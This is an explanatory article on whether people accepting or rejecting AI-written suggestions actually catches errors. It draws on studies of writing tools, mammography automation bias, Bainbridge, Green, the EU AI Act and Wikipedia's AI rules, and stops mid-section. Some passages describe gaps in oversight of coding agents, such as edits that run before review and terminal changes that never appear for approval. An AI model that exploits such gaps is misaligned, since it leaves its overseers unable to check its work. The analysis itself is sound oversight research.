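# Accepting or rejecting AI suggestions: does human review keep machine-written text reliable?

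## How accept-or-reject interfaces work, and what would make one a quality control

Accept-or-reject interfaces are a common way of writing with artificial intelligence. A language model proposes some text, and a person accepts, rejects or edits it. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to produce more of it. Email programs, grammar checkers, chat assistants and programming tools all work this way. The proposal may be a suggestion of anything from a word to a paragraph, or a full draft that the person reviews as a whole, such as an email, a report or a set of code changes.

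Organisations that use such tools often count the person's click as quality control, because they assume that someone who saw the text before it went out would have stopped it if something was wrong. But people can click accept after reading carefully or without reading at all, and the accepted text looks the same either way. The click controls quality only to the extent that people stop bad suggestions, and how often they do so depends partly on how the interface presents the choice.

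### One suggestion from start to finish

Jakesch and colleagues (2023) built a writing assistant for the experiment in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, modeling it on Smart Compose, the Gmail feature that suggests how to finish a sentence. When a participant stops typing for 750 milliseconds, the editor requests a suggestion from a server. About a second and a half after the pause began, the suggestion starts to appear letter by letter, with random delays that make it look as if a partner were typing. When the suggested sentence ends, the editor requests more text until there are at least two sentences. The participant can press Tab or click a button to accept the suggestion one word at a time, or press another key to discard it and request a new one.

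Word-by-word acceptance makes suggestions easy to edit. A writer who likes the first six words of a suggestion but not the seventh can stop pressing Tab and type her own ending.

Nothing in this sequence tests whether the suggestion is true. *Gmail Smart Compose* (2019), the paper that introduced Google's system, says the system is meant to help users write by reducing repetitive typing. Google's page *Use Smart Compose in Gmail* says that suggestions are on by default and that Tab accepts them, and warns that the feature may not predict factually correct information. The user has to do any checking in the second or so before pressing Tab.

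### The main forms

Completion is the oldest of the forms in wide use, and it works for code as well as prose. In GitHub's instructions for Copilot, its assistant for programmers, a programmer types the opening of a class (a basic building block of a program), sees the rest in grey, and presses Tab to accept it. The programmer can also describe the code in a comment in ordinary English, and Copilot will propose code to match. How much one key press accepts depends on the editor. According to GitHub's list of shortcuts, Tab accepts only the first line in Xcode, where another key combination accepts the full suggestion, while Eclipse has a separate shortcut for accepting only the next word. Copilot can also propose changes away from where the programmer is typing. Microsoft's *Inline suggestions from GitHub Copilot in VS Code* gives the example of a programmer who adds a parameter to a function,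 after which Copilot proposes updates to the code that uses the function. Pressing Tab once moves to the proposed edit, pressing it again accepts the edit, and pressing Escape dismisses it.

Itemised revisions apply to text that already exists. Cal State Fullerton's *How do I use Grammarly in the Rich Content Editor?* describes the classic version, in which the writer clicks Accept or Dismiss on each issue before the next one appears. Grammarly has also built batch acceptance, where one action accepts several suggestions. The company says its engineers started from a model that estimated confidence in each suggestion, and tuned it so that the bundles saved time without being too aggressive. The software's confidence therefore helps determine which suggestions a writer can accept as a group. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) observe in *Think Before You Accept* that commercial chat assistants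 typically return a long list of proposed revisions and then ask only whether to apply them all.

*Content-Driven Local Response* (2025), a paper about answering email on a phone, describes an earlier study in which Fu and colleagues compared sentence suggestions with whole suggested emails. Users given whole emails became editors and finished faster. Those given sentence suggestions felt a greater sense of agency and produced more original content. The 2025 paper combines the two approaches, offering optional sentence suggestions first and then an optional pass over the entire email.

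Code changes made by agents are the newest form. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, editing files and running commands, and its changes may span a whole project. Microsoft's instructions for Copilot edits let the programmer accept or undo everything at once, one file at a time, or one "chunk" of changed lines at a time. *Reviewing and controlling agent changes*, a guide for another Microsoft editor, explains why the smallest unit is useful. If an agent makes ten changes to a file and nine are right, the programmer can keep the nine and undo the other. The same guide recommends accepting everything "when you trust the output," but a review is supposed to establish whether the output can be trusted.

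### The choices that set them apart

The unit of review is the amount of text that one decision covers, which can be a word, an issue, an email or every file that an agent touched. Interfaces also differ in whether someone requested the text. Completions appear without a request, whereas an agent works on a task that somebody set. A third difference, which gets too little attention, is what happens if the person does nothing.

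| Form | Unit of review | Who asks | How the person decides | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word and sentence completion | A word, a sentence, some lines of code | Usually nobody | A key press per suggestion or per word | The suggestion stays out |
| Itemised revisions | One change to existing text | The writer, or nobody if the checker runs by itself | Separate decisions or batch acceptance | The old wording stays |
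| Full draft | The whole message or document | Usually the writer | Use it, edit it or discard it | Usually nothing goes out |
| Agent's code changes | One edit, one file or all files | The programmer | Keep or undo at any of these levels | The change may already be in the files |

The last cell needs explaining. Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes* states that edits awaiting review in its VS Code editor are already saved to disk, so running the program includes them. Clicking "Keep" only removes the mark showing that an edit is pending. GitHub (2025) adopted the labels "Keep" and "Undo" because they better reflected what was happening. Microsoft's other guide, however, tells users that changes are not saved until they accept them. A programmer who believes this may unknowingly run unreviewed code.

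According to the reference page, preparing changes for the project's version history ("staging" them) also automatically keeps the corresponding pending edits. Changes that an agent makes through terminal commands or scripts never appear in the list of pending edits, so a person can resolve every item there without having seen all of the agent's work. An older mode, which Microsoft plans to remove in February 2027, can keep pending edits automatically after a set delay.

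Accepting suggestions can also take less effort than rejecting them. Tao and colleagues point out that when a list of revisions ends in one question, accepting all of them takes one click, while accepting only some requires evaluating and acting on each item. Full drafts have a similar imbalance, since a person who rejects one must write the text herself or ask again. Completions are more balanced because the writer can accept one with a single key or ignore it and keep typing with no extra effort.

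Checking a suggestion also takes effort, probably more than clicking does, so an interface with perfectly balanced buttons can still make careful rejection difficult. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, suggests that assistance helps most when a doctor can check the output easily, for instance by looking at the region of an image that the software has flagged. A diagnosis in fluent prose is harder to check, because doing so takes much the same reasoning as reaching a diagnosis alone. Sánchez presents this as an untested hypothesis. It extends naturally to writing, where a reader can see a misspelling on the page but has to search for a reference to find out that it is made up.

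### Four outcomes and one formula

Suppose that every suggestion is either sound or flawed, and that the person either accepts it or does not. That gives four outcomes. Let *p* be the share of suggestions that are flawed. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of flawed suggestions that the reviewer rejects or corrects. The false rejection rate, *r*, is the share of sound suggestions that the reviewer rejects. Out of all the suggestions shown, the four outcomes then have these shares:

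| | Accepted | Rejected or corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestion | *p*(1 − *c*): an escaped error | *pc*: a catch |
| Sound suggestion | (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*): a useful acceptance | (1 − *p*)*r*: a false rejection |

Accepted text comes only from the left-hand column. Its flawed share is therefore the upper cell divided by the sum of the two:

flawed share of accepted text = *p*(1 − *c*) / [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)]

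In words: take the bad suggestions that got through and divide them by everything that got through. (If the reviewer repairs some flawed suggestions and keeps the repaired versions, these count as sound text and lower the share slightly.)

In an experiment by Tao and colleagues, students in a university data science course wrote short research proposals, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 returned eight suggestions on each. Four suggestions were sound, and four contained errors the researchers had planted. One flawed suggestion offered a fabricated or misapplied theory with fictitious references, one an irrelevant data source, one an illogical reading of possible results, and one a structure unsuited to a proposal. A note on the screen warned that AI content can include mistakes. The 65 students who only accepted or rejected each suggestion accepted 81% of the sound ones and 65% of the flawed ones.

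Here *p* was 50%, *c* was 35% and *r* was 19%. Of every 100 suggestions, these students accepted 32.5 flawed and 40.5 sound ones, so 44.5% of the accepted material was flawed, compared with 50% without any review. Review lowered the flawed share by about five and a half percentage points, even though the students decided on every item separately with a warning in view.

Odds make it easier to see why review had so little effect. Before review, the odds that a suggestion is flawed are *p* to (1 − *p*). Review multiplies those odds by (1 − *c*)/(1 − *r*). If a reviewer rejects flawed and sound suggestions at the same rate (*c* = *r*), the multiplier is 1 and the flawed share stays the same, however many suggestions they reject. Someone who rejects a fifth of all suggestions at random looks discerning but has no effect on the flawed share. The students' multiplier was 0.65/0.81, or about 0.8.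 A reviewer who rejected 90% of flawed suggestions and 10% of sound ones would have a multiplier of one ninth, and would have reduced the flawed share of the same material from 50% to 10%.

The researchers made half of the suggestions flawed for teaching and measurement, which is far more than a usable product would produce. With *p* at 5% and the students' other rates unchanged, about 4.1% of the accepted text would be flawed. That low rate would come almost entirely from the model rather than the review. The estimate holds only if *c* stays the same when errors are rare, and *c* might fall because people can become less attentive to a recurring prompt that is nearly always harmless (habituation).

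*r* also needs some caution, because rejecting a correct answer is a mistake in medicine or arithmetic but may be a matter of taste in writing. Tao and colleagues note that the value of a sound suggestion can depend on the student's goals, so some of that 19% was probably good judgement. The catch rate doesn't have this problem, at least where the flaw is a fictitious reference, because accepting one is a mistake whatever the student's goals.

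An accept-or-reject step works as quality control if *c* is well above *r* for the errors that matter in that use, and high enough given the harm a missed error would do. Both conditions have to hold at the speed and volume of the actual job, and they are hard to check. A company's logs record how many suggestions people accepted, which is the denominator of the formula, but not which of them were flawed. So much of the useful evidence comes from researchers who plant errors and count how many get through review.

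### Automation bias

One reason to expect reviewers to catch few of the errors is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without enough independent checking. Researchers first described it in aviation and later documented it in medicine.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured automation bias in 27 radiologists, who each read 50 mammograms (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023). For each image, the radiologists saw a BI-RADS category that they believed came from an AI system, then assigned their own. BI-RADS is a standard system for describing breast images, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). A category is not a diagnosis, but it guides what happens to the patient next. The advice was right for all of the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists grounds to trust it, and wrong for twelve of the next forty.

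| Readers | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the advice was right but differed more when it was wrong, and even the most experienced readers got fewer than half of those cases right. The advice was right in 28 of the 40 later cases, or 70%. If the readers' accuracy with right advice held for those 28, the inexperienced group would have got about 62% of the 40 cases right, the moderately experienced about 64% and the very experienced about 71%. The first two groups would therefore have scored higher by copying the machine every time, and the very experienced group would have scored only about one percentage point lower.

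This result may not fully carry over to other settings. The AI was simulated, with answers the researchers had chosen in advance. Sánchez notes that its error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers also acknowledged that they had no comparison with radiologists reading without AI. The size of the drop therefore reflects both errors caused by bad advice and errors the readers would have made on their own.

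A later experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), had nine readers judge 20 brain scans both with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers gave the rating "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings either way. So bad advice did sway the inexperienced readers, compared with their own unaided work. With groups this small, it is hard to tell whether expertise protects readers fully, as it did here, or only partly, as Dratsch and colleagues found.

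People can also be misled when software fails to flag something, a form of automation bias that catch rates don't measure. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers. On cancers that the AI failed to flag, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers found) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. An accept button only applies to what the software proposes, so if a drafted report leaves out an important finding, there may be no suggestion to reject.

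The mammogram study is only suggestive evidence about written text. Its advice was a category from a short list, and participants could check it against the image already on the screen. A suggested paragraph may make several claims, some of which can be checked only by leaving the document. Fluent wording may also convey more confidence than the content deserves, which Sánchez considers a plausible worry that the studies in the review did not test directly. The experiment shows that trained people follow bad advice, but it cannot be used to determine the value of *c* for an email.

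### What "control" can mean

People who say that a human remains in control of machine-written text tend to conflate three things: catching errors, deciding what the text says, and feeling like its author.

Catching errors, which *c* measures, requires a standard of error that does not depend on the reviewer's opinion. A copy editor can do it very well for a text whose argument she had no part in. Deciding what the text says is a separate task, which determines whose ideas end up on the page. A writer might verify every fact in every suggestion and still make a different argument from the one she would have made without them, because the suggestions kept favoring one position. This influence is called steering, and Jakesch and colleagues built their assistant to test for it. To detect it, a researcher has to compare what people write with and without the suggestions, since each accepted sentence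 may be accurate.

Researchers mostly learn whether writers feel like the author of a text by asking them. Tao and colleagues cite work by Draxler and others in which writers who accepted substantial AI contributions reported less ownership. That feeling may or may not be justified. A student who chose her own topic, hypothesis and wording may rightly feel that the proposal is hers, but it may still contain a theory that the model made up.

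An interface can do well on one of these and badly on another. *Content-Driven Local Response* describes a comparison of email tools in which people felt a stronger sense of agency with sentence suggestions than with whole drafts. That is a reason to prefer sentence suggestions if people want their emails to feel like their own, but it doesn't show that those who felt more in charge would have noticed a wrong date.

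## Three views of what human acceptance achieves

People who build, study and regulate these tools disagree about what makes human acceptance a useful check. Some want suggestions to be short, with a separate decision on each. Others want the person to judge a whole draft, a plan or a finished result. A third group thinks the size of the text matters much less than whether the reviewer has any way to recognise an error. A person can hold parts of more than one view.

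### The case for short suggestions

On this view, a person can read a twelve-word suggestion in full before deciding on it, so her acceptance at least covers words she has seen. Someone who accepts a six-page report may not have read all of it.

The next premise is that rejecting a whole draft takes more work than ignoring a suggested sentence, so a writer has a reason to put up with a mediocre draft. When rejecting text takes almost no effort, accepting it is better evidence of what the person thinks of it. Tao and colleagues add that accepting a whole list of revisions at once saves thought as well as clicks.

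The last premise is that a short suggestion has to fit something the person has already written. Her half-written paragraph and her idea of where it is going give her a standard to judge the suggestion by. *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication* (Fu, Newman and colleagues, 2023) found, in an experiment using GPT-3, that people with sentence suggestions still had to plan their own replies. Planning takes time, but according to this argument it also keeps the writer in charge.

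According to Fu and colleagues, designers kept suggestions short because they assumed that longer ones would take so long to evaluate that they would distract writers or slow them down. This reasoning is about speed and doesn't show that people judge short suggestions well.

English Wikipedia's volunteer editors have adopted rules that treat reviewed copy-edits differently from generated articles. Their guideline on writing articles with large language models now prohibits using a model to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. Editors may use a model to translate articles from other Wikipedias. They may also ask a model to suggest changes to their own writing and adopt some of them after human review, as long as the model adds no content of its own. The earlier rule had only stopped people from generating new articles from scratch. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt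 stronger rules against AI-generated content*, reported that more than 40 editors took part in the discussion and overwhelmingly supported the change.

The copy-editing exception soon became narrower. On 22 March 2026 the guideline let a model suggest "refinements," but within a week editors had changed this to "basic copyedits," the wording in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026). Wikipedia's information page on large language models, which explains the rules but is not a rule itself, limits basic copyediting to spelling, punctuation, capitals, simple formatting and uncontroversial changes of style, such as splitting an overlong sentence. Substantial rephrasing counts as rewriting. Even basic changes need a human check, because the model may lack the context that justifies a long sentence or an unusual name.

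Several other language editions draw a similar line. Ukrainian editors may use AI to proofread text they wrote by hand, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian Wikipedia has banned the creation and editing of articles using AI*. French Wikipedia adopted its ban in September 2026 with the support of 92% of 113 voters, but experienced contributors can still use AI for some corrections of form if they keep control of the content and verify it, according to KultureGeek's *Wikipédia en français interdit désormais l'IA générative pour rédiger des articles*. The German ban, which passed 208 to 108, is stricter. It covers text created *or edited* with a language model, though The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* mentions exceptions for translation and research.

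Barkeep49, an influential English Wikipedia editor whom Adair interviewed, said it was important to Wikipedians that humans write the content, though he thought models had their uses. Lebleu, who proposed the guideline, was worried about AI agents that can disrupt articles around the clock, on a scale no human editor could match. Neither reason has much to do with the length of a suggestion. David Lovett, another veteran editor, liked the spirit of the guideline but thought it too lenient.

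The rule also depends on who supplies the content. It allows a model to correct two hundred commas in an editor's article but not to add a six-word claim. It therefore only partly supports the case for short suggestions, because many of them add claims. For example, an email program that completes "The meeting is on" with "Thursday at 3" has supplied a fact.

The guideline also warns that a model can go beyond its instructions and change the meaning of a text, so that the cited sources no longer support it. Suppose a model edits "the drug was linked to liver damage" to "the drug caused liver damage." All three premises hold, since the new version is short, fits the paragraph, and can be rejected with one keystroke. But the writer will notice the error only if she remembers the source or rereads it.

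### The case for reviewing the whole result

People seem to design products around this view more often than they defend it in print. Designers who have an email assistant write a complete reply, or give a programming agent one button for keeping all its changes, assume that the user can judge the output as a whole.

The first premise is that small approvals become reflexes. Suppose a writer receives a 600-word report as 40 suggestions of 15 words each and spends two seconds on each one. She will finish in 80 seconds, but reading the report once at about 240 words a minute would take two and a half minutes, so she can't have read everything she accepted. Tao and colleagues cite a case study by Du and Chen in which students at a private language institute described mechanically clicking "accept, accept" on whatever ChatGPT suggested. That shows the habit exists, but not that the same students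 would have read a complete draft more carefully.

The second premise is that some faults show only in the whole. A reply to a customer's three questions might answer only two, even though every sentence is polite and correct. A report might give one figure in its summary and another on page four. Wikipedia's information page on large language models mentions similar faults in encyclopedia articles, such as information repeated across sections or a summary box that disagrees with the text, as problems that editors may use a model to find. In software, an agent asked to speed up a slow sales page might do so by showing yesterday's figures. Each changed line could be valid code, and a programmer approving the lines one by one might never ask whether old figures were acceptable. She would be more likely to consider this if the agent first showed her a plan that included "store the figures overnight."

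Another argument is that as models improve, more of their long suggestions will be worth the time it takes to evaluate them, as Fu and colleagues expected. Their participants were also more satisfied when they edited complete drafts. But the researchers concluded only that designers should suit the assistance to the task. This is a much weaker claim than saying that people judge better when they see the whole text.

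Even someone who reads the whole reply will notice an unanswered question only if she remembers that the customer asked it. She probably will if she planned her own reply, but if she started from a fluent draft, she may assume it covers everything it should. A writer can also accept sentences one at a time and then read the whole reply before sending it, so the disagreement matters mainly when she has time for only one of these procedures.

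Wikipedia's editors have largely rejected reviewing a whole generated article as a safeguard. They don't allow unaltered model output even on draft pages, which hold articles that still need improvement. An editor who is reasonably certain that a model wrote some text can act on it without first identifying a particular error, and whoever adds or restores the text has to show that it complies with the rules.

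Part of their argument is that spot checks can miss errors. The information page describes a user who checks a few points, sees no problem and is then inclined to accept the rest, although even 10% false content would be a huge problem in an encyclopedia. If an article makes 20 claims and two are false, a reader who checks three at random will find nothing wrong about 72% of the time.

Reading the other 17 claims carefully might not help her either. In IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026), Lebleu calls citations that don't support the text "extremely commonplace" in generated articles. A reader can find such an article convincing from beginning to end, because the error appears only when she opens the source.

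### The case that the reviewer matters more than the unit

The third view is that approval controls quality only if the reviewer could have noticed the error. She needs enough knowledge to recognise it, enough time to look for it, and some evidence that did not come from the model. A pharmacist may notice a wrong dose that a copy editor would miss. A copy editor with a free afternoon and a library can find an invented reference, but probably won't if she has thirty emails to approve before lunch.

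A reviewer who lacks any one of these can't reliably make up for it with the other two. If she had each of them for 80% of the errors, and the gaps were independent, she would have all three for only about half. Changing the length of the suggestions wouldn't help with the other half, and neither would asking the same model whether its claim is true, since its answer isn't independent evidence.

#### Bainbridge on what automation leaves to people

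Lisanne Bainbridge, a cognitive psychologist who studied how people run industrial processes, made the classic version of this argument in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). Designers automate what they can, often because they consider human operators unreliable, and leave the rest to the operators, who usually have to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Bainbridge thought that automation made it harder for operators both to take manual control and to monitor the plant. People lose skills they don't practise, so an operator who rarely runs the plant by hand is out of practice when something unusual goes wrong and she has to take over. People also can't keep watching closely when almost nothing happens, and Bainbridge cited research that put the limit at about half an hour. She concluded that operators of automated systems need more training than before, even though they seem to have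 less to do.

She also saw a problem in asking people to approve a computer's decisions. If an organisation uses a computer because it decides better or faster than people, those people can't check its decisions as it makes them. They can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, and they have little basis for doing so if the computer is used because their own judgement was not good enough.

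The argument applies fairly well to writing. An analyst who writes a weekly report has to read the figures first. After a year of approving drafts instead, she may have read very few of them, and so know less to check the next draft against. But Bainbridge's operators were short of time because the plant kept running while they decided what to do. A reviewer can put a paragraph aside, phone someone and come back an hour later. If she is short of time, it is usually because of her employer, who could give her more.

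#### Green on policies that require human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021), a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, made a similar argument against governments. He surveyed 41 policies that require a person to oversee an algorithm used in government, such as one that gives a judge a risk score. Some of these policies call for "meaningful" oversight, which broadly means that the person can overrule the algorithm, understands it and doesn't rely on it too heavily.

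Green finds two flaws in policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. First, according to the evidence Green reviews, people can't do what the policies ask of them. Second, if the oversight doesn't work, requiring it gives governments a false sense of security and makes faulty algorithms look legitimate. It also lets the agencies and the companies that sell the software avoid responsibility for harm, because they can always blame the human overseer.

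Catching a few errors is better than catching none if having a reviewer changes nothing else, but an organisation might accept a worse model because someone will check its output. Suppose it would insist on a model with 5% flawed output without review, but accepts one with 10% with review. If its reviewers do only as well as the students who only accepted or rejected suggestions in Tao and colleagues' study, about 8.2% of the accepted text will be flawed, which is worse than using the stricter model without reviewers. To match the stricter model, the reviewers would have to cut the odds of a flaw by slightly more than half, whereas those students cut them by about a fifth.

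Green wants institutions to carry the burden, but doesn't propose removing people from decisions. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide empirical evidence that its proposed human oversight will work. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Before anyone relies on an accept button, the same approach would require measuring what share of errors reviewers catch.

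Time also limits overseers, who "are on a tight schedule" and "have many cases to review," Green told the Financial Times in remarks collected in Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). The example given was Gmail's spam protection, where people may also be poor judges of which accounts to ban.

#### What Article 14 asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act does rely on human oversight, but legislators wrote a warning about automation bias into the law itself. Article 14 covers systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable the people who oversee it to:

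- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware that they may rely on its output automatically or too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe stop.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising people at a distance by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

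Most of the list in Article 14 concerns overseers' knowledge and authority. The article doesn't limit how many outputs one person may have to review or set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. It comes closest to requiring independent evidence in its rule on separate verification, which covers only biometric matches.

Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard if the bias comes from a system's design or the context in which people use it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the Act for concentrating on providers and not adequately addressing these causes. A hospital or an employer largely decides how many cases a reviewer gets and what happens to her if she is slow, while the provider may know neither. The analysis also considers how hard it would be to enforce a duty to make people aware of the bias.

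Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW institute in Germany, said in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is looking over its output.

As of October 2026, no provider has to comply with Article 14. Its duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as certain ones used in employment, education or law enforcement. A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force six days before that date and postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Systems built into products already covered by EU safety law have until 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the new timetable applies to Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's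 Chapter III, and Article 14 is in Section 2. The article will probably never apply to ordinary email or grammar assistants, because they aren't high-risk systems.

#### How far the argument reaches

This view explains Wikipedia's exception for translation better than the case for short suggestions does. A translated article is long, and a model may have written every sentence of it, but the reviewer can check it against the original, which is independent evidence of what the translation should say. According to UA.News, Ukrainian editors must also be fluent in both languages and review the result thoroughly.

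Knowledge and evidence may still not be enough for a reviewer to catch errors. Even the most experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment, who had the image in front of them, were usually wrong when the advice was wrong. This view can also be tested only if its supporters say beforehand what a reviewer needs. Otherwise they could explain any missed error by saying that the reviewer lacked something.

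### Where the views part

The three views differ first on whether length affects scrutiny. If people read short suggestions more carefully, they should catch a smaller share of errors as the text gets longer. Those who prefer reviewing whole drafts could accept this for wrong dates and bad references but still expect the opposite for omissions and contradictions. Bainbridge's and Green's arguments suggest that length will make little difference to errors the reviewer cannot recognise. To compare these predictions fairly, a researcher has to give reviewers of short and long texts the same errors, because longer texts normally contain more.

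A reviewer may judge her first ten suggestions well but her two-hundredth badly as her attention fades. A short experiment could therefore favour separate decisions on each suggestion, even if this approach would fail over a working week. Reviewers of full drafts get tired too, so the useful comparison is between people who have reviewed the same amount of text, whether in many pieces or a few.

AI suggestions can also influence what the writer decides to say. Supporters of short suggestions rely on the writer having her own plan, but a suggestion can change that plan before she has finished making it. With a full draft, she starts from the model's structure. Expertise in the subject protects her less against this influence than against errors. Wikipedia's editors deal with this by not letting the model contribute content, but people who use these tools to get content can't do that.

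The same acceptance rate also means something different under each view. If rejecting is easy and people read what they accept, a rate of 90% suggests that most of the suggestions were good. If approval has become a reflex, the rate mostly reflects that habit. If the reviewers couldn't have recognised the errors, the rate shows only that the text looked right to them.

Finally, they disagree about whether a better interface can help. Someone who favours short suggestions would divide the text into smaller pieces and make rejecting as easy as accepting. Someone who favours whole drafts would reduce the number of prompts and ask the reviewer to approve a plan or a finished result. Someone who sides with Bainbridge and Green would judge a change by whether it gives the reviewer something she lacked, such as the source next to the claim or more time per item. With only a warning that AI makes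 mistakes, she would know to be careful but not which reference is invented.

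## Whether short, separate suggestions are judged more carefully

Suppose a model drafts a report with 40 factual claims, and each claim independently has a 5% chance of being wrong. On average the draft will contain two errors, and it has an 87% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). A piece of the report with only two claims has about a 10% chance of containing an error, so accepting it is much less risky than accepting the whole draft.

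But the report still needs all 40 claims. A writer who builds it from 20 pieces takes the smaller risk 20 times, and the pieces contain two errors in total, just as the draft did. If she corrects 35% of the errors, as students who only accepted or rejected suggestions did in the experiment by Tao and colleagues, she will miss an average of 1.3, whether the text reached her in one piece or in 20. Working in short pieces would halve that number only if it raised the share of errors she corrects from 35% to 67.5%.

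The unit of review does change how much good text she loses when she rejects something. Suppose now that she can't edit, still notices 35% of the errors, and rejects any unit in which she notices one:

| | One draft of 40 claims | 20 pieces of two claims |
|---|---|---|
| Expected errors before review | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that a unit contains an error | 87% | 10% |
| Share of the text she throws away, on average | 51% | 3.5% |
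| Share of accepted claims that are wrong | 3.3% | 3.3% |

She would reject about half of all drafts, although most of their claims were sound, and the drafts she kept would be no more accurate than the pieces she kept. Most people can edit a draft, so they rarely have to keep or reject it whole. But anyone who must give up 38 good claims to remove two bad ones has a reason to accept the bad ones.

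The case for short suggestions therefore depends on whether people notice more of the errors in them, and whether people act on more of the errors they notice because they lose less by rejecting a short suggestion. If neither is true, dividing the text changes the number of clicks without making review more reliable.

### Whole replies and single sentences

Fu and colleagues directly compared sentence suggestions with whole-reply suggestions. They recruited 120 people in the United States who had listed politics as a hobby and asked them to act as a legislator's staff. Each person answered three letters from constituents on subjects such as health insurance and climate change. Forty people wrote without help, 40 could request sentences from GPT-3, and 40 could request a whole reply from it.

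People in the sentence group typed "@" to get a menu of five suggestions, and could first highlight the part of the letter they wanted to answer. People in the whole-reply group clicked a button to get a complete draft in the editor, which they could then change or send.

| | No suggestions | Sentences | Whole replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for three replies | 16.4 minutes | 15.8 minutes | 8.5 minutes |
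| Share of the final text that came from GPT-3 | none | 51% | 76% |
| Average length of a reply | 116 words | 91 words | 88 words |
| Helpfulness, as rated by other people (0 to 1) | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

People given whole replies finished in about half the time. They sent 31 of their 120 replies (25.8%) unchanged, and discarded the draft to write their own only twice. People given sentence suggestions accepted about half the suggestions they requested (3.3 of 6.6 per reply). They were also more inclined to say they had written the emails themselves.

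The sentence suggestions were probably worse than the whole replies, so this isn't clear evidence that people judged short suggestions more strictly. For a continuation, GPT-3 saw only the last 30 tokens before the cursor (a token is a word or part of one), whereas for a whole reply it saw the entire letter. The software also cut off each sentence suggestion at 20 tokens, sometimes before the main point, and participants complained that the suggestions were repetitive or out of context. When people highlighted part of the letter first, they accepted 60.5% of suggestions, compared with 36.7% when they didn't. Both kinds of suggestion had the same length limit, so relevance is a more likely explanation for that gap than length.

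No one planted errors in the suggestions, so the experiment doesn't measure how many errors either group caught. Participants who sent a draft unchanged may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong, and one who did so said the draft was close to what they would have written. The people with sentence suggestions may have rejected sound and flawed ones at the same rate, which would have left the same share of their text flawed.

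The timings suggest that the typical participant given whole draft replies had time to read and think about them. The average letter was 97 words long and the average draft 74, so reading both would take about 43 seconds at 240 words a minute. These participants spent an average of two minutes and 50 seconds on each reply, though some may have barely looked at the draft.

The sentence group may have had more to read than the group given whole drafts. A menu of five suggestions, each up to 20 tokens long, could contain roughly 75 words, about as many as one whole draft. Participants opened between six and seven menus per reply, which comes to as many as 500 words of suggestions for a 91-word reply. They spent nearly four of their 15.8 minutes choosing from the menus, or about 12 seconds per menu, whereas reading 75 words would take 19 seconds. Many suggestions were probably shorter than the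 limit, but people seem to have skimmed. The argument that people can easily read a short suggestion in full depends on them getting one at a time.

The helpfulness ratings came from 1,000 other people, who rated how strongly they agreed that a reply was "helpful and reasonable." The generic replies that real legislators send out automatically scored 0.24, GPT-3's unedited drafts scored 0.62, and the replies that participants produced from such drafts scored 0.69. So participants seem to have improved the drafts, even though they left a quarter of them unchanged. But a rater who sees only a letter and a reply can't tell whether the legislator supports the bill that the reply praises, so a false promise might even raise the score.

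These results support using whole drafts if the aim is to answer a lot of mail quickly in a way that readers like. They provide very little evidence about whether a staffer would have noticed a wrong date or an invented vote.

### Sentences, paragraphs and four-word phrases

Dhillon, Molaei and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration*, compared suggested sentences with suggested paragraphs. They asked 131 people, recruited through a university health system, to write three argumentative essays of at least 250 words. Participants wrote one essay without help, one with GPT-3 suggesting the next sentence, and one with it suggesting the next paragraph. Participants pressed Tab for up to five suggestions. They worked in video sessions with their cameras on and screens shared so that the researchers could check that nobody used another AI tool.

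Two raters scored the essays from 1 to 7 for how well they answered the question, how concise they were and how well they argued. Compared with writing alone, sentence suggestions lowered the score by 0.29 points and paragraph suggestions raised it by 0.18. Paragraph suggestions also increased writing speed by about a fifth, while sentence suggestions had no clear effect on speed.

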